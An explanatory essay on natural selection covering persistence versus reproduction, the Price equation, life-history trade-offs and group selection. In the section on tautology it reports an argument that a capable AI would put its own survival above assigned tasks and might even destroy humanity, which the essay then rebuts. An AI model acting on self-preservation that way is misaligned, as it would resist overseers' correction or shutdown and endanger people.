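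This kind of selection can therefore fill a place with durable things without producing any survival behaviour. It can't produce new kinds of post either. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that selection without replication or fresh variation may only be able to sort what was there at the start, and the variety can only shrink. Since lost posts are never replaced, the field is eventually empty.

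### When things make copies

Now suppose there are 1,000 durable things that disappear at 1 per cent a year and never copy themselves. Beside them are ten fragile things that die at 10 per cent a year but make copies at 12 per cent. The durable things last 100 years on average and the fragile ones only ten. But the fragile population grows by 2 per cent a year while the durable one shrinks by 1 per cent, so the two are equal when

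1,000 e^(−0.01t) = 10 e^(0.02t)

which gives t = ln(100)/0.03, or about 154 years. There are then about 215 of each. A century later there are about 1,600 fragile things and 80 durable ones.

These are averages, and a small population can still die out by chance. If deaths and copyings happen independently at these rates, the line from a single fragile founder dies out with probability 10/12. All ten lines therefore die out with probability (10/12)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent.

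A type's growth rate is its copying rate minus its death rate, so it can gain by copying faster or dying more slowly, though living things often can't do both at once. Copying doesn't guarantee an advantage. If the fragile things copied at 9 per cent instead of 12, they would shrink by 1 per cent a year, just like the durable ones, and would never catch up.

### The Price equation

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that covers both sorting and copying. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) lists what we need to use it: an earlier population, a later population, the value of some trait for every member of both, and a link from each later member to one earlier member. The link can be descent, or it can connect a thing to its own earlier self. Price thought that selection could apply to collections of inanimate objects.

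Let member i make up a share qᵢ of the earlier population and have trait value zᵢ. Let wᵢ be the number of its successors, including itself if it survives, and let w̄ be the average of w. (This is the actual number, not the expected one that defines fitness.) The successors of i make up a share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the later population. If their average trait value is zᵢ + Δzᵢ, the new average for the whole population is

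z̄′ = Σ qᵢwᵢ(zᵢ + Δzᵢ) / w̄

Subtracting the old average z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives

w̄Δz̄ = (Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ − w̄z̄) + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

The bracket is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The last sum is the average of wΔz. So the equation is

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

The first term is selection. The second is transmission, or how much successors differ from the members they came from.

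Suppose four bacteria have protective coats 1, 2, 3 and 4 units thick, an average of 2.5. After a dry spell they leave 0, 1, 1 and 2 successors, so the average number of successors, w̄, is 1. The selection term is (0 + 2 + 3 + 8)/4 − 2.5 = 0.75. Each successor's coat is half a unit thinner than its parent's, so the transmission term is −0.5 and the average thickness rises by 0.25. The successors' coats are 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 3.5 units thick, an average of 2.75, which confirms the result.

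If each successor's coat were one unit thinner, the average would fall by 0.25 even though selection favoured thick coats. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* describes a similar case, a singing tradition in which songs become simpler over the generations despite selection for complexity. Singers with complex, unpredictable songs have more prestige and attract more pupils, but the pupils forget the surprising turns and replace them with something more obvious.

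The fence posts fit the same equation. Stone posts have a trait value of 1 and wooden posts 0, and w is a post's chance of standing for another year, 0.99 for stone and 0.95 for wood. The selection term is 0.01, and the transmission term is zero because a post doesn't change its material. Stone's share therefore rises by 0.01/0.97, or about one percentage point, in the first year.

The rise slows down later because the variance of the trait shrinks. *The inductive theory of natural selection* (2014) rewrites the covariance as a slope multiplied by this variance, so selection has no effect when the variance is zero. Among the posts, the variance falls from 0.25 at the start to 0.10 after 50 years and 0.02 after 100. Selection reduces the variance it depends on unless something supplies new differences.

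The equation accounts for change but doesn't forecast much by itself. According to *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013), we can't apply it repeatedly to predict later generations, because it yields only the new average and the next step requires the full distribution. *From episodes to populations* similarly calls the equation diagnostic rather than generative.

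Even the line between the equation's two terms is partly a choice. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the biologist Steven Frank imagines very sick individuals who have no offspring, but whose offspring would have differed greatly from them. The standard form of the equation leaves out these hypothetical offspring. An alternative form, which the philosopher Samir Okasha prefers, counts their difference from their parents as a bias in transmission.

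### Selection without reproduction

Biologists often use a narrower idea of selection than Price's. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals vary, variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in fitness. Fence posts don't meet the last condition because they have no offspring.

The chemist James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis proposed that life and its environment regulate each other in ways that keep the planet habitable. Critics objected that natural selection could not have produced such regulation, since there is only one Earth and it leaves no descendants.

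In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle (2025) argues that Lewontin's recipe should include differences in persistence as well as in reproduction, with a thing's resemblance to its earlier self taking the place of heredity. His main example is the clade, an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade can't reproduce, but it can outlast other clades. In a laboratory vessel of bacteria, for example, a mutation might make one cell's descendants differ in the temperature at which they grow best. At a steady temperature the mutation is a handicap, because some descendants grow badly or not at all. If the temperature keeps changing, the varied clone may be the one that survives.

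Doolittle has also helped develop a theory called "It's the song, not the singer". The song is a pattern of interaction, such as the nitrogen cycle, and the singers are the different microbes that convert nitrogen from one form to another. As long as the cycle runs, anything that can perform one of its steps can live off it, so new species replace those that die out. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, notes that the modern nitrogen cycle has lasted about 2.7 billion years while the species in it have changed greatly.

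The theory also holds that such cycles affect which genes spread, because some genes would never have become common without them. This is hard to test, and *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* compares the difficulty to replaying evolution to see how much of it was due to chance.

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that survival alone can count as natural selection, but only in a population whose members differ. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every child in a class may be good at music because the school trained them all, or because it admitted only children who passed a music exam. Training explains why these particular children are musical, while the exam explains why the class contains musical children instead of others. An explanation by selection is like the exam, whereas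 a history of how one Earth changed is like the training.

In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) think the important question is whether persistence explains anything, which depends on how the process works and not on whether it deserves the name "Darwinian".

### Dice with and without memory

*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (Arthur and Nicholson, 2024) uses dice to compare several such processes. Each die lasts for as many turns as the number it shows, so a high roll represents a stable planet.

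In the first game, called selection by survival, the player rolls many dice once and removes each die after the number of turns it shows. With six-sided dice, the average roll starts at 3.5. By the fourth turn only fours, fives and sixes remain, and the average is 5.

The second game, sequential selection, uses one die. Each roll stays for as many turns as the number it shows, and then the player rolls again. Ashby's homeostat worked in much the same way. The average roll is still 3.5, but the average number showing at a random moment is about 4.33, because higher numbers stay longer.

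The die does not become more likely to roll high in either game. The average rises in the first game because the low rolls drop out, and it is high in the second because an observer arrives more often during a long stay than a short one.

Arthur and Nicholson then add memory. In one version, the die starts with a single face and gains another whenever it lands on its highest number. The expected number showing after t turns is about (2∛(6t) + 1)/3, which is 12 after 1,000 turns and 121 after a million. With memory, later rolls really are better on average than earlier ones. Progress is slow because each added face makes the die less likely to land on its highest number.

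In *Selection Principles for Gaia*, Arthur and Nicholson (2022) had already tried these ideas with a more detailed simulation, the Tangled Nature Model. Its species have random effects on one another and on their shared environment, and individuals are more likely to reproduce when those effects are favourable. Each experiment had 1,000 runs, each starting with 500 individuals.

Without mutation, the average population of the surviving runs rose over time only because runs with small populations died out. When the researchers restarted each extinct run with a new set of species, most runs eventually reached a large, stable population, and restarts became rare. As with the single die, short-lived sets were replaced until one lasted.

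With mutation, the average population and the number of species grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and upheavals became rarer. When a new mutant upset the dominant species, their replacements came from a pool of rare species, and this pool tended to be larger after each upheaval. The species' combined effect on the environment was consistently positive, but it didn't improve over time. This result shows how a whole ecosystem can become more stable without leaving offspring, but it isn't evidence for selection without reproduction, because the individuals in the model reproduce and compete throughout.

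### Building on earlier success

Arthur's 2026 paper gives three conditions for what he calls cumulative selection: a system's features vary at random, some states last longer than others, and a new state lasts about as long as the states just before it. The third condition is a form of memory, which the simpler dice games lack.

He illustrates this with an imaginary combination lock from the biologist Richard Dawkins. It has 23 wheels with 26 letters each, and the target is a line from *Hamlet* about a weasel. Spinning all the wheels once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average to find the line. If each wheel stops once it shows the right letter, and the wheels have to stop in order, the search takes about ten minutes. If they can stop in any order, it takes about a minute and a half.

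Adding more locks does little to make up for a lack of memory. A billion random spins can be expected to find a phrase of about six letters, and a billion locks with a billion spins each would find one of only about twelve. Arthur concludes that the huge number of planets in the galaxy doesn't make it likely that one of them would acquire a complex system of regulation by luck alone.

The lock works quickly because a partly correct setting already lasts longer than a wrong one. An ordinary lock stays shut even with 22 letters right, so a search would be no faster than guessing at random. Anyone who uses cumulative selection to explain a complex feature therefore has to show that the intermediate stages were also more durable. A more durable state doesn't have to be more complex. Cave fish, for example, have lost their sight and are fitter without it.

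The fence posts don't meet Arthur's conditions, because no new variation arises. He compares such cases to a series of finer and finer sieves, which let only the smallest beads through but never make a bead smaller.

Adler (2026) asks in *How Information Evolves* whether differences in persistence could have driven a search of this kind before anything could copy itself. His model, stability-driven assembly, starts with the letters A, B and C. In every generation, the program removes expired strings, adds five fresh letters, and joins 100 randomly chosen pairs of strings. The string ABCABA lasts 100 generations, ABA and ABC last 50, AB and BC last 30, and all others last one.

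Long-lived strings accumulate, so the program picks them more often as parts for new strings. Adler tracks the result with Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a population is spread over different kinds. Entropy fell from about 6 bits to about 4, roughly equivalent to going from 64 equally common kinds to 16. When the program recombined pieces of strings instead of joining whole ones, entropy fell to about 3 bits, equivalent to about eight equally common kinds.

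In the comparison runs, Adler gave every string a lifetime of one generation, which removed long lifetimes as well as the differences between lifetimes. Giving every string the same long lifetime would be a cleaner comparison. He also chose the lifetimes himself, and they helped the longest-lived string to form. That string is made by joining ABC to ABA, two of the longer-lived strings, and it would have formed much less often if its parts had been short-lived.

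In a chemical version, small molecular fragments replace the letters, and a formula based on features such as size and rings sets each compound's lifetime between 1 and 40 generations. The number of different compounds rose above 200 and then fell to about 50. After 1,000 generations, one compound made up about half the population (Adler gives 54 per cent in one place and 45 in another). The formula is a rough approximation of real chemistry, and the model leaves out solvents and reaction speeds.

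Adler places these results at the lowest of four levels. At the higher levels, molecules first help others to form, then speed up their own production, and finally copy a sequence, as genes do. The simulations don't go that far. Adler (2026), in *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, acknowledges that differences in persistence can concentrate a population on a few kinds without leading to open-ended evolution.

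### Is it a tautology?

Arthur and Wilkinson call selection by survival "(almost) a tautological observation", because whatever survives must have had properties that allowed it to. Jamie Freestone builds a much larger claim on the same idea in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argues that if anything deserves to be called a goal, it is self-perpetuation, and that all other apparent goals derive from it. Anything that fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, so he expects a capable AI to put its own survival before any task people give it. He concedes that the premise is tautological but says it is hard to deny.

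It is hard to deny, but it doesn't support Freestone's conclusion. A student has to be alive to sit an exam, but sitting the exam isn't a way of staying alive. Freestone also mentions predators that wipe out their own prey, and says that an AI might destroy humanity and then shut down because nobody was left to run the power stations. If he judges how good something is at perpetuating itself only by whether it lasts, no observation could contradict him.

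To predict which type will succeed, we need to know what causes success before we see the outcome. For example, a biologist can show that one strain of bacteria pumps an antibiotic out of its cells and predict that it will take over when the drug is present. The prediction could fail. If the pump is the cause, disabling it should remove the advantage.

A single case is rarely enough to show that a feature caused something to survive. Hermida and Okasha compare such a case to one toss of a coin with a slight bias towards heads. If the coin lands heads, nobody can tell whether the bias or chance was responsible. The same is true of a single biosphere that acquires a helpful feature and then survives.

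In a population that reproduces, offspring also have to inherit the difference for selection to change the average. Suppose the successors of the four bacteria all had coats of exactly 2.5 units, whatever their parents' coats. The selection term would still be 0.75, but the transmission term would be −0.75, so the average wouldn't change.

Small advantages also need many rounds of selection to matter. A type that makes up 1 per cent of a population and leaves 1 per cent more successors than its rival takes about 460 generations to reach half. If conditions change and the advantage disappears before then, the type may stay rare.

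Freestone's prediction about AI would therefore need evidence that systems differ in how much they protect themselves, that later systems inherit this difference, and that the more self-protective ones become more common as a result. If people copy the systems they find most useful, selection could just as well favour those that don't resist being switched off.

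## Why organisms give up survival to reproduce

Selection can favour a type whose members give up their own survival if their offspring more than make up for the loss. A sockeye salmon swims back from the ocean to the stream where it hatched, spawns, and dies within a week or two. A salmon that stayed at sea to survive would leave no offspring, so every sea-going sockeye descends from fish that made the journey.

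Survival and reproduction conflict because an animal has limited food and time. Energy that goes into eggs can't go into repairing the body, and an animal can't hide while fighting for a mate. Biologists call this a life-history trade-off, where "life history" means the schedule on which an organism grows, breeds and dies.

### One large brood or many small ones

In 1954 the ecologist LaMont Cole compared an annual plant, which seeds once and dies, with a perennial that seeds every year and never dies. In an example from *Life History Trade-offs* (2020), the perennial has ten offspring a year. If every seed grows into a plant that can breed the following year, one perennial becomes eleven plants, counting itself. An annual needs eleven offspring to leave as many, because it dies. Cole wrote that switching from annual to perennial was "exactly equivalent to adding one individual to the average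 litter size" (quoted in Hughes, 2017, *Between semelparity and iteroparity*).

If immortality benefits a plant no more than producing one extra seed, it is hard to explain why any plant lives long. This puzzle, known as Cole's paradox, depends on the model's assumption that every individual lives to its maximum age, so no seedling dies young. Blomquist (2007) describes this simplification in *Population Regulation and the Life History Studies of LaMont Cole*.

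Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the paradox by letting young and adults die at different rates. Counting only females, let a mother that breeds once have B young, and one that breeds every year have b. Young survive to the next season with probability sⱼ, and adults that breed every year do so with probability sₐ. One mother is then followed, on average, by

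- sⱼB females if she breeds once and dies
- sⱼb + sₐ females if she breeds every year

Breeding once is therefore the better strategy when B − b > sₐ/sⱼ (Munch, 2018, *Notes on Life History Theory*). In Cole's case all adults and young survive, so the threshold is one extra offspring. If adults survive with probability 0.5 and young with probability 0.01, a mother needs more than 50 extra young to make up for dying. If the journey to the breeding site is so dangerous that only 2 per cent of adults would live to repeat it, the threshold falls to two.

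Years when most young die also favour living longer. Suppose single breeders and repeat breeders both grow by 20 per cent in a normal year, a growth factor of 1.2, but surviving adults contribute 0.5 of the repeat breeders' 1.2. If nine tenths of the young die one year in ten, the growth factor that year is 0.12 for single breeders and 0.07 + 0.5 = 0.57 for repeat breeders. Over the long run, the single breeders shrink by about 5 per cent a year and the repeat breeders grow by about 11 per cent.

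An animal can also divide its energy between breeding and survival. Let E be the share it spends on breeding. Suppose that spending everything yields one surviving daughter on average, and that an animal that doesn't breed has a 0.8 chance of surviving the year. Using the survival curve from *Life History Trade-offs*, the growth factor is

λ = E + 0.8(1 − Eᶻ)

where a low z means that even a little breeding does a lot of harm. If z = 1, λ is highest at E = 1, so the best strategy is to spend everything and die. If z = 2, it is highest at E = 0.625, and the animal's chance of surviving the year is then about 0.49. Even the repeat breeder gives up a good deal of its survival to reproduce.

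### Death after breeding

Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez (2026), in *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals*, count about 5,000 animal species known to breed only once, out of roughly a million named species. In some of these, death isn't just the result of a hard season. Gems, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Reproductive Suicide*, collect experiments and accidents in which something stopped the usual process:

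| Species | What stopped it | Usual lifespan | Lifespan afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sockeye salmon | Castration before spawning | 4.8 years | 8.5 years |
| Octopus (females, from the start of egg-laying) | Removal of the optic gland | 51 days | 277 days |
| Brown antechinus, a mouse-like marsupial (males) | Capture before mating | 1 year | 3 years |
| European eel | Life in an aquarium, with no migration to the sea | About 9 years | 88 years |
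| Soybean | Removal of flowers | 119 days | 179 days |

The figures aren't all comparable, because those for salmon and octopus are maximum lifespans, the soybean's are averages, and the eel's comes from a single animal. But they show that these bodies could last much longer than they usually do.

Salmon fit Charnov and Schaffer's explanation well. Species that breed once tend to make long, risky migrations, which leave little chance of a second trip. They use more than 70 per cent of their energy reserves in breeding, while related species that can breed again use less than 60 per cent.

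A different explanation applies to the antechinus, whose males die within weeks of their only mating season. Females share the males' nests and habitat but can live for two years and breed twice, so the males' surroundings probably don't kill them. Fisher and Salguero‐Gómez point to competition between males, which mate for 12 to 14 hours at a time to keep rivals away. Stress hormones fuel this effort but destroy the immune system. All the males die, however often they mated, unless they have been castrated.

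### Ageing and late reproduction

Most animals that breed repeatedly still age, partly because selection has less effect on what happens late in life. Suppose an animal has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, never ages, and has one offspring on every birthday. It has a 64 per cent chance of reaching its second birthday but only an 11 per cent chance of reaching its tenth. Now suppose a mutation gives it one extra offspring at age two and kills it just before it turns ten. The mutation adds 0.64 offspring on average and removes about 0.54, so in a population of steady size it spreads until no member of the species lives to ten.

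Some genes help early in life and do harm later, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. A variant of the *APOE* gene that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease may be a human example. *The evolution of ageing* (Mc Auley, 2024) reports that among 795 Tsimane women, who forage and farm in Bolivia, those with two copies of the variant had more children than the others.

The disposable soma theory, which Thomas Kirkwood proposed in 1977, adds a mechanism. An animal has to divide its energy between reproducing and repairing its body, or soma. If predators will probably kill a mouse within two years, genes that direct energy to producing young will spread more than genes that direct it to keeping the mouse healthy for twenty.

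Biologists used fruit flies to test whether later breeding leads to longer lives. In the 1980s Michael Rose and others bred flies from eggs laid by old parents (about four to eight weeks), according to *Genetic, Environmental, and Stochastic Components of Lifespan Variability*. Only flies still alive and fertile at that age could contribute to the next generation. *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila* describes a similar experiment that ran for more than 35 years, which Luckinbill and colleagues first reported in 1984. The selected flies live about 40 to 50 per cent longer than the controls but lay fewer eggs when young.

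These experiments are good evidence that long life can evolve at the expense of early reproduction. They don't show that the flies live longer because they moved energy from eggs to repair, and other experiments count against that explanation. *Scaling life as an interspecies hallmark of aging* describes work on nematode worms in which removing the cells that make eggs and sperm lengthens the worms' lives, but removing the whole reproductive organ doesn't, although both operations leave them sterile. If saved energy were the whole explanation, both operations should lengthen the worms' lives. Gems and colleagues also distinguish the deaths of salmon from those described by the disposable soma theory, because a spawning salmon breaks down its own tissues to feed reproduction instead of merely failing to repair them.

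The evidence from mammals is also mixed. In *Sterilization and contraception increase lifespan across vertebrates*, Garratt, Lagisz and colleagues (2025) used records of zoo and aquarium mammals from 117 species. Blocking reproduction was associated with a life expectancy about 10 per cent longer, according to the Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals* (2025). Males benefited from castration but not from vasectomy, so testosterone seems to matter more than fathering young. Women who had undergone sterilising surgery had slightly shorter lives than other women.

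The trade-off can also disappear when researchers compare individuals. In *Early-life reproductive success predicts lifespan*, Cattelan and Valenzano (2026) followed male killifish, which live for only a few months, and found that those with more reproductive success early in life lived longer. They attribute this to differences in quality between the fish. Similarly, richer people tend to have both bigger houses and more expensive cars, even though each could afford a better car by buying a smaller house. Each fish may therefore still face a trade-off, but the result shows that reproduction need not be what makes some fish die sooner than others.

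### Single cells that kill themselves

Some single-celled organisms die in an orderly way that their own genes control, even though a dead cell can't divide. When a virus infects *E. coli*, cells of some strains destroy themselves before the virus can finish multiplying. Refardt, Bergmiller and Kümmerli found in 2013 that this greatly benefits the surviving bacteria, while the infected cell loses almost nothing because the virus would have killed it anyway.

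Suppose an infected cell has a 5 per cent chance of recovering. By killing itself it gives up 0.05 of a surviving cell on average, so the suicide gene gains if the act saves more than 0.05 neighbours that carry the same gene. Cells that grow from one founder usually do carry it. (This is an example of kin selection.)

Suicide is harder to explain in cells that aren't already doomed. Durand, Rashidi and Michod reported in 2011 that when cells of the green alga *Chlamydomonas* die in a controlled way, they release substances that help others grow, while cells that burst uncontrollably harm their neighbours. But this benefit doesn't prove that controlled death evolved to provide it. Nedelcu and colleagues argued in the same year that some of these deaths may be side effects of genes that do something useful in healthy cells. To show that death is an adaptation, biologists have to compare strains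 with and without the mechanism and find that the mechanism increases fitness under natural conditions.

### Carrying out habits or pursuing fitness

*The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), by John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, describes organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. An animal behaves in ways that raised its ancestors' fitness, whether or not they raise its own. On this view, organisms can sacrifice survival for reproduction without having fitness as their goal.

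A reed warbler feeds its young by following a rule, apparently without having fitness as a goal. It feeds the large, gaping mouth in its nest, which usually belongs to its own chick. If a cuckoo has laid an egg there, the warbler may feed a cuckoo chick several times the warbler's size, even after the chick has pushed the warbler's eggs out. A bird that was pursuing fitness, and understood what had happened, would stop feeding the chick.

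Many habits are flexible. Some birds, for example, lay fewer eggs when food is short, which can leave them with more surviving young than a full clutch would. Biologists can often predict such behaviour by asking what would maximise fitness. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha examines when this reasoning is legitimate.

Okasha's main condition for treating an organism as an agent with a goal is unity of purpose, which means that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall end, and so complement one another. A spawning salmon seems to meet this condition. Its muscles, hormones and instincts work together to produce offspring, and survival is a means to that end, which the salmon gives up once it has spawned.

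Genes within one body can benefit from different outcomes. Some male mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which damages sperm that lack it. A male with one copy can pass it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring instead of the usual half, although in many forms of the haplotype, two copies kill an embryo. This benefits the DNA but harms the mouse, so it is misleading to treat everything in the mouse as a strategy for one goal.

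Okasha's account is compatible with Tooby and Cosmides's. A salmon can behave as if it were trying to maximise fitness without representing fitness at all, but only to the extent that its habits suit its surroundings. We need to know the habits themselves to predict what it will do in an unfamiliar environment.

### Contraception as a test

Humans are an unusually good test because they can understand fitness and plan for it. They have also changed their environment so that sex need not lead to reproduction. The United Nations estimated that about 874 million women used a modern method of contraception in 2021.

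In its 2024 population report, the UN put the world's fertility rate at about 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990 and around five in the 1950s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the rate that keeps a population steady without migration. South Korea's rate was 0.75 in 2024. If it stayed there, 100 people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren between them.

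If people wanted as many descendants as possible, men would offer to pay sperm banks. Instead, sperm banks have to pay or recruit donors. Many people do want children, and some have fewer than they would like because of housing costs or infertility. But wanting only two children is a different goal from wanting as many descendants as possible.

In a 2012 study of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants, Goodman, Koupil and Lawson found that small families led to fewer descendants in later generations, even though children from smaller families did better at school and earned more. This is evidence against one possible defence of fitness as a goal, that small families could lead to more descendants in the long run because well-educated children could go on to have more children of their own.

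A better reply is that selection hasn't stopped. People still differ in how many children they have, and some of the differences are heritable. Milot and colleagues (2011) found that the average age at first birth among women on Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, fell from about 26 to 22 over about 140 years. They attributed much of the change to genetic evolution. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that inherited differences could make world fertility recover.

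How quickly this happens depends on what children inherit or learn from their parents. Suppose a tenth of women have three children each and the rest have 1.5. If all the children go on to have families the same size as their parents did, the large-family group grows from 10 to 64 per cent of the population in four generations. If half the children from large families have small families instead, and no children from small families have large ones, the group's share falls to about 9 per cent after one generation, even though its members have twice as many children.

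Selection could bring the birth rate back up by spreading a fondness for babies, a sense of religious duty to have them, or carelessness with contraception. A person could have any of these without wanting to leave as many descendants as possible, so a recovery in the birth rate wouldn't show that people had acquired fitness as a goal.

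## When a group acts for its own survival

A honeybee worker that stings a bear usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the bear's skin and tears away part of her body. Even if nothing kills them early, most summer workers live only about six weeks, but the colony can last for years. Its workers shiver or fan their wings to keep the brood at about 35 °C, and they store honey for the winter. When the hive gets crowded, the old queen leaves with many of the workers and founds a second colony.

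The entomologist William Morton Wheeler called such colonies superorganisms. *Understanding Stress Response in Superorganisms* reprints a passage in which he writes that he can find no purpose in an ant colony beyond maintaining itself until it can reproduce. A herd of deer running from wolves also looks like a group trying to survive, but each deer may only be saving itself. To tell these cases apart, we need to know the level of selection, meaning the kind of unit (gene, cell, organism or group) whose differences in success drive evolutionary change.

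### Hamilton's rule and sterile workers

Altruism, in biology, is behaviour that lowers an animal's own reproduction and raises another's. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours it:

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the altruist loses and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full sisters in most animals and 1/4 for half-sisters. If an animal gives up one offspring so that a full sister can have three more, rb is 1.5 and the behaviour spreads. For a half-sister, rb is 0.75 and the behaviour dies out.

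A worker insect raises siblings instead of her own young, so r is her relatedness to those siblings divided by 1/2, her relatedness to her own young. In ants, bees and wasps, males develop from unfertilised eggs, so a female's relatedness is 3/4 to full sisters and 1/4 to brothers. If her mother has mated with one male and raises equal numbers of each sex, her average relatedness to siblings is 1/2 and r is 1. A female who could raise two young alone then does better to stay if her help lets her mother raise three more. If two males instead father equal numbers of the daughters, the average falls to 3/8 and r to 3/4, so her help must add more than 2.67 siblings to be better than raising two young.

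Sterile workers evolve more easily when females mate with a single male. According to *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026), biologists now widely accept that colonies with permanently separate workers arose only in lineages where females mated with one male.

A gene that made every carrier sterile would disappear with its first carriers. But a honeybee larva's food largely determines whether she becomes a queen or a worker, so queens can pass on genes that take effect only in workers. Workers have almost no offspring, so selection can favour a fatal sting if it helps the colony more than the worker's remaining labour would have.

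### Winning in every group and losing overall

Suppose there are two groups of ten, and each member starts with one offspring. Each cooperator gives up one offspring and creates five, which are shared equally among all ten members of its group, including itself. Selfish members receive the same share but give up nothing. Offspring behave like their parents.

| | Cooperators before | Offspring per cooperator | Offspring per selfish member | Cooperators after |
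|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 (80%) | 4 | 5 | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Group B | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 | 2 | 2 of 18 (11%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Selfish members do better than cooperators in both groups, yet cooperators increase overall because most of them live in the group that grows faster.

The two-level form of the Price equation separates these effects. Let z be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a selfish member, and let Wᵢ and Zᵢ be the averages of w and z in group i. For groups of equal size and perfect inheritance,

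w̄Δz̄ = Cov(Wᵢ, Zᵢ) + average over groups of Covᵢ(w, z)

The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them. In the example, the first term is (4.2 × 0.8 + 1.8 × 0.2)/2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.36. The covariance within each group is −0.16, so the second term is −0.16 and the total is 0.20. Dividing the total by the average number of offspring, three, gives a rise of 0.067, from 50 to about 57 per cent.

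If both groups had started with five cooperators, the first term would have been zero and the cooperators' share would have fallen to 42 per cent. Even in the original example, the cooperators' gain is temporary if the groups stay separate, because selfish members will gradually take over group A as well. Cooperation lasts only if something keeps bringing cooperators together in new groups.

### Selecting beetles and hens by the group

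In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade tested whether selection between groups could change a population. He started small colonies of flour beetles with 16 adults each and counted the beetles after 37 days. In one line he founded new colonies from the largest old ones, and in another from the smallest. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, colonies averaged 178 beetles in the line selected for large size and 20 in the line selected for small size. Flour beetles eat one another's eggs and pupae, so a beetle may benefit from behaviour that shrinks its colony.

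Egg farmers have a similar problem. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens often peck and even cannibalise their cage mates, so breeding from the best individual layers can reduce total output. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) instead kept each father's offspring together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole family. Between the second and sixth generations, annual deaths fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent, and annual production rose from 91 to 237 eggs per hen housed. Unselected hens that lived alone had an annual death rate of 9.1 per cent. But Muir had no unselected hens in shared cages, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from other changes over those years.

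*Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) lists twelve laboratory studies of group selection, all of which found a significant response. Goodnight thinks the responses were larger than classic theory predicted partly because selecting whole groups also selects the ways their members affect one another. In one of his own experiments, he selected communities of two beetle species for population size or for how many beetles emigrated. When he separated the species, the differences between the selected lines disappeared.

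These experiments show that selection between groups can work, but not how often it does in nature. Wade founded each new colony from a single old one, which let differences between colonies build up. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that help group selection most: small groups, close relatives, few migrants and no survivors from groups that fail. Many biologists think wild populations rarely meet all of these conditions.

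### One theory in two notations

Muir's cages held families, so a gentle hen spared her relatives as well as improving her group. Many biologists say that kin selection and group selection are the same process in two notations, and the two groups of ten show why. Each cooperator loses one offspring and creates five, so c = 1 and b = 5. Goodnight argues that relatedness is, more generally, the share of the total variance that lies between groups. Here that is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, so

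rb − c = 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8

Multiplying by the total variance, 0.25, gives 0.20, the same result as the two-level Price equation. The cooperators' share increases when r is above 1/5. If the groups had started with seven and three cooperators instead of eight and two, r would have been 0.16 and the cooperators' share would have fallen to 48 per cent.

Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, rejects the claim that the two approaches are equivalent, arguing that some group selection isn't kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes predicts the wrong direction of change. The rule can fail when the effects of cooperation don't simply add up. Suppose animals interact in pairs with relatedness r = 1/4, and cooperating lowers an animal's own fitness by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. Hamilton's rule predicts that cooperation will fail, since 1/4 ×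 2 = 0.5 is less than 1. But if two cooperators who meet each gain an extra 3, a rare cooperator meets another a quarter of the time and gains −1 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25 on average, so cooperation spreads.

Defenders avoid this error by defining b and c as average effects, estimated by regression across the whole population. *The purpose of adaptation* derives the rule from the Price equation this way. The rule then gives the right direction of selection, but b and c can change as cooperators become more common, so it's less useful for forecasting. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* concludes that most critics compare a narrow version of kin selection with a general version of group selection. Much of the dispute is therefore about definitions, but it matters to anyone who wants to apply the rule to measured costs and benefits.

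### When a group has its own purpose

Selection between groups doesn't by itself give a group a purpose. If groups whose members see better leave more offspring, part of the selection for good eyesight is between groups, even if each animal's eyes help only that animal. *Capturing the superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) therefore distinguishes group selection from group adaptation, in which selection shapes a group's traits as if to maximise the group's reproduction.

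They looked for six links between the mathematics of selection and the mathematics of maximisation. One is that if every group is already doing as well as it can, no rare variant should spread. This link fails in the cooperation example, where a group does best when all ten members cooperate and have five offspring each. A selfish mutant in such a group would have 5.5 offspring and leave the other nine with 4.5 each, so the mutant type would spread even though every group had been at its best.

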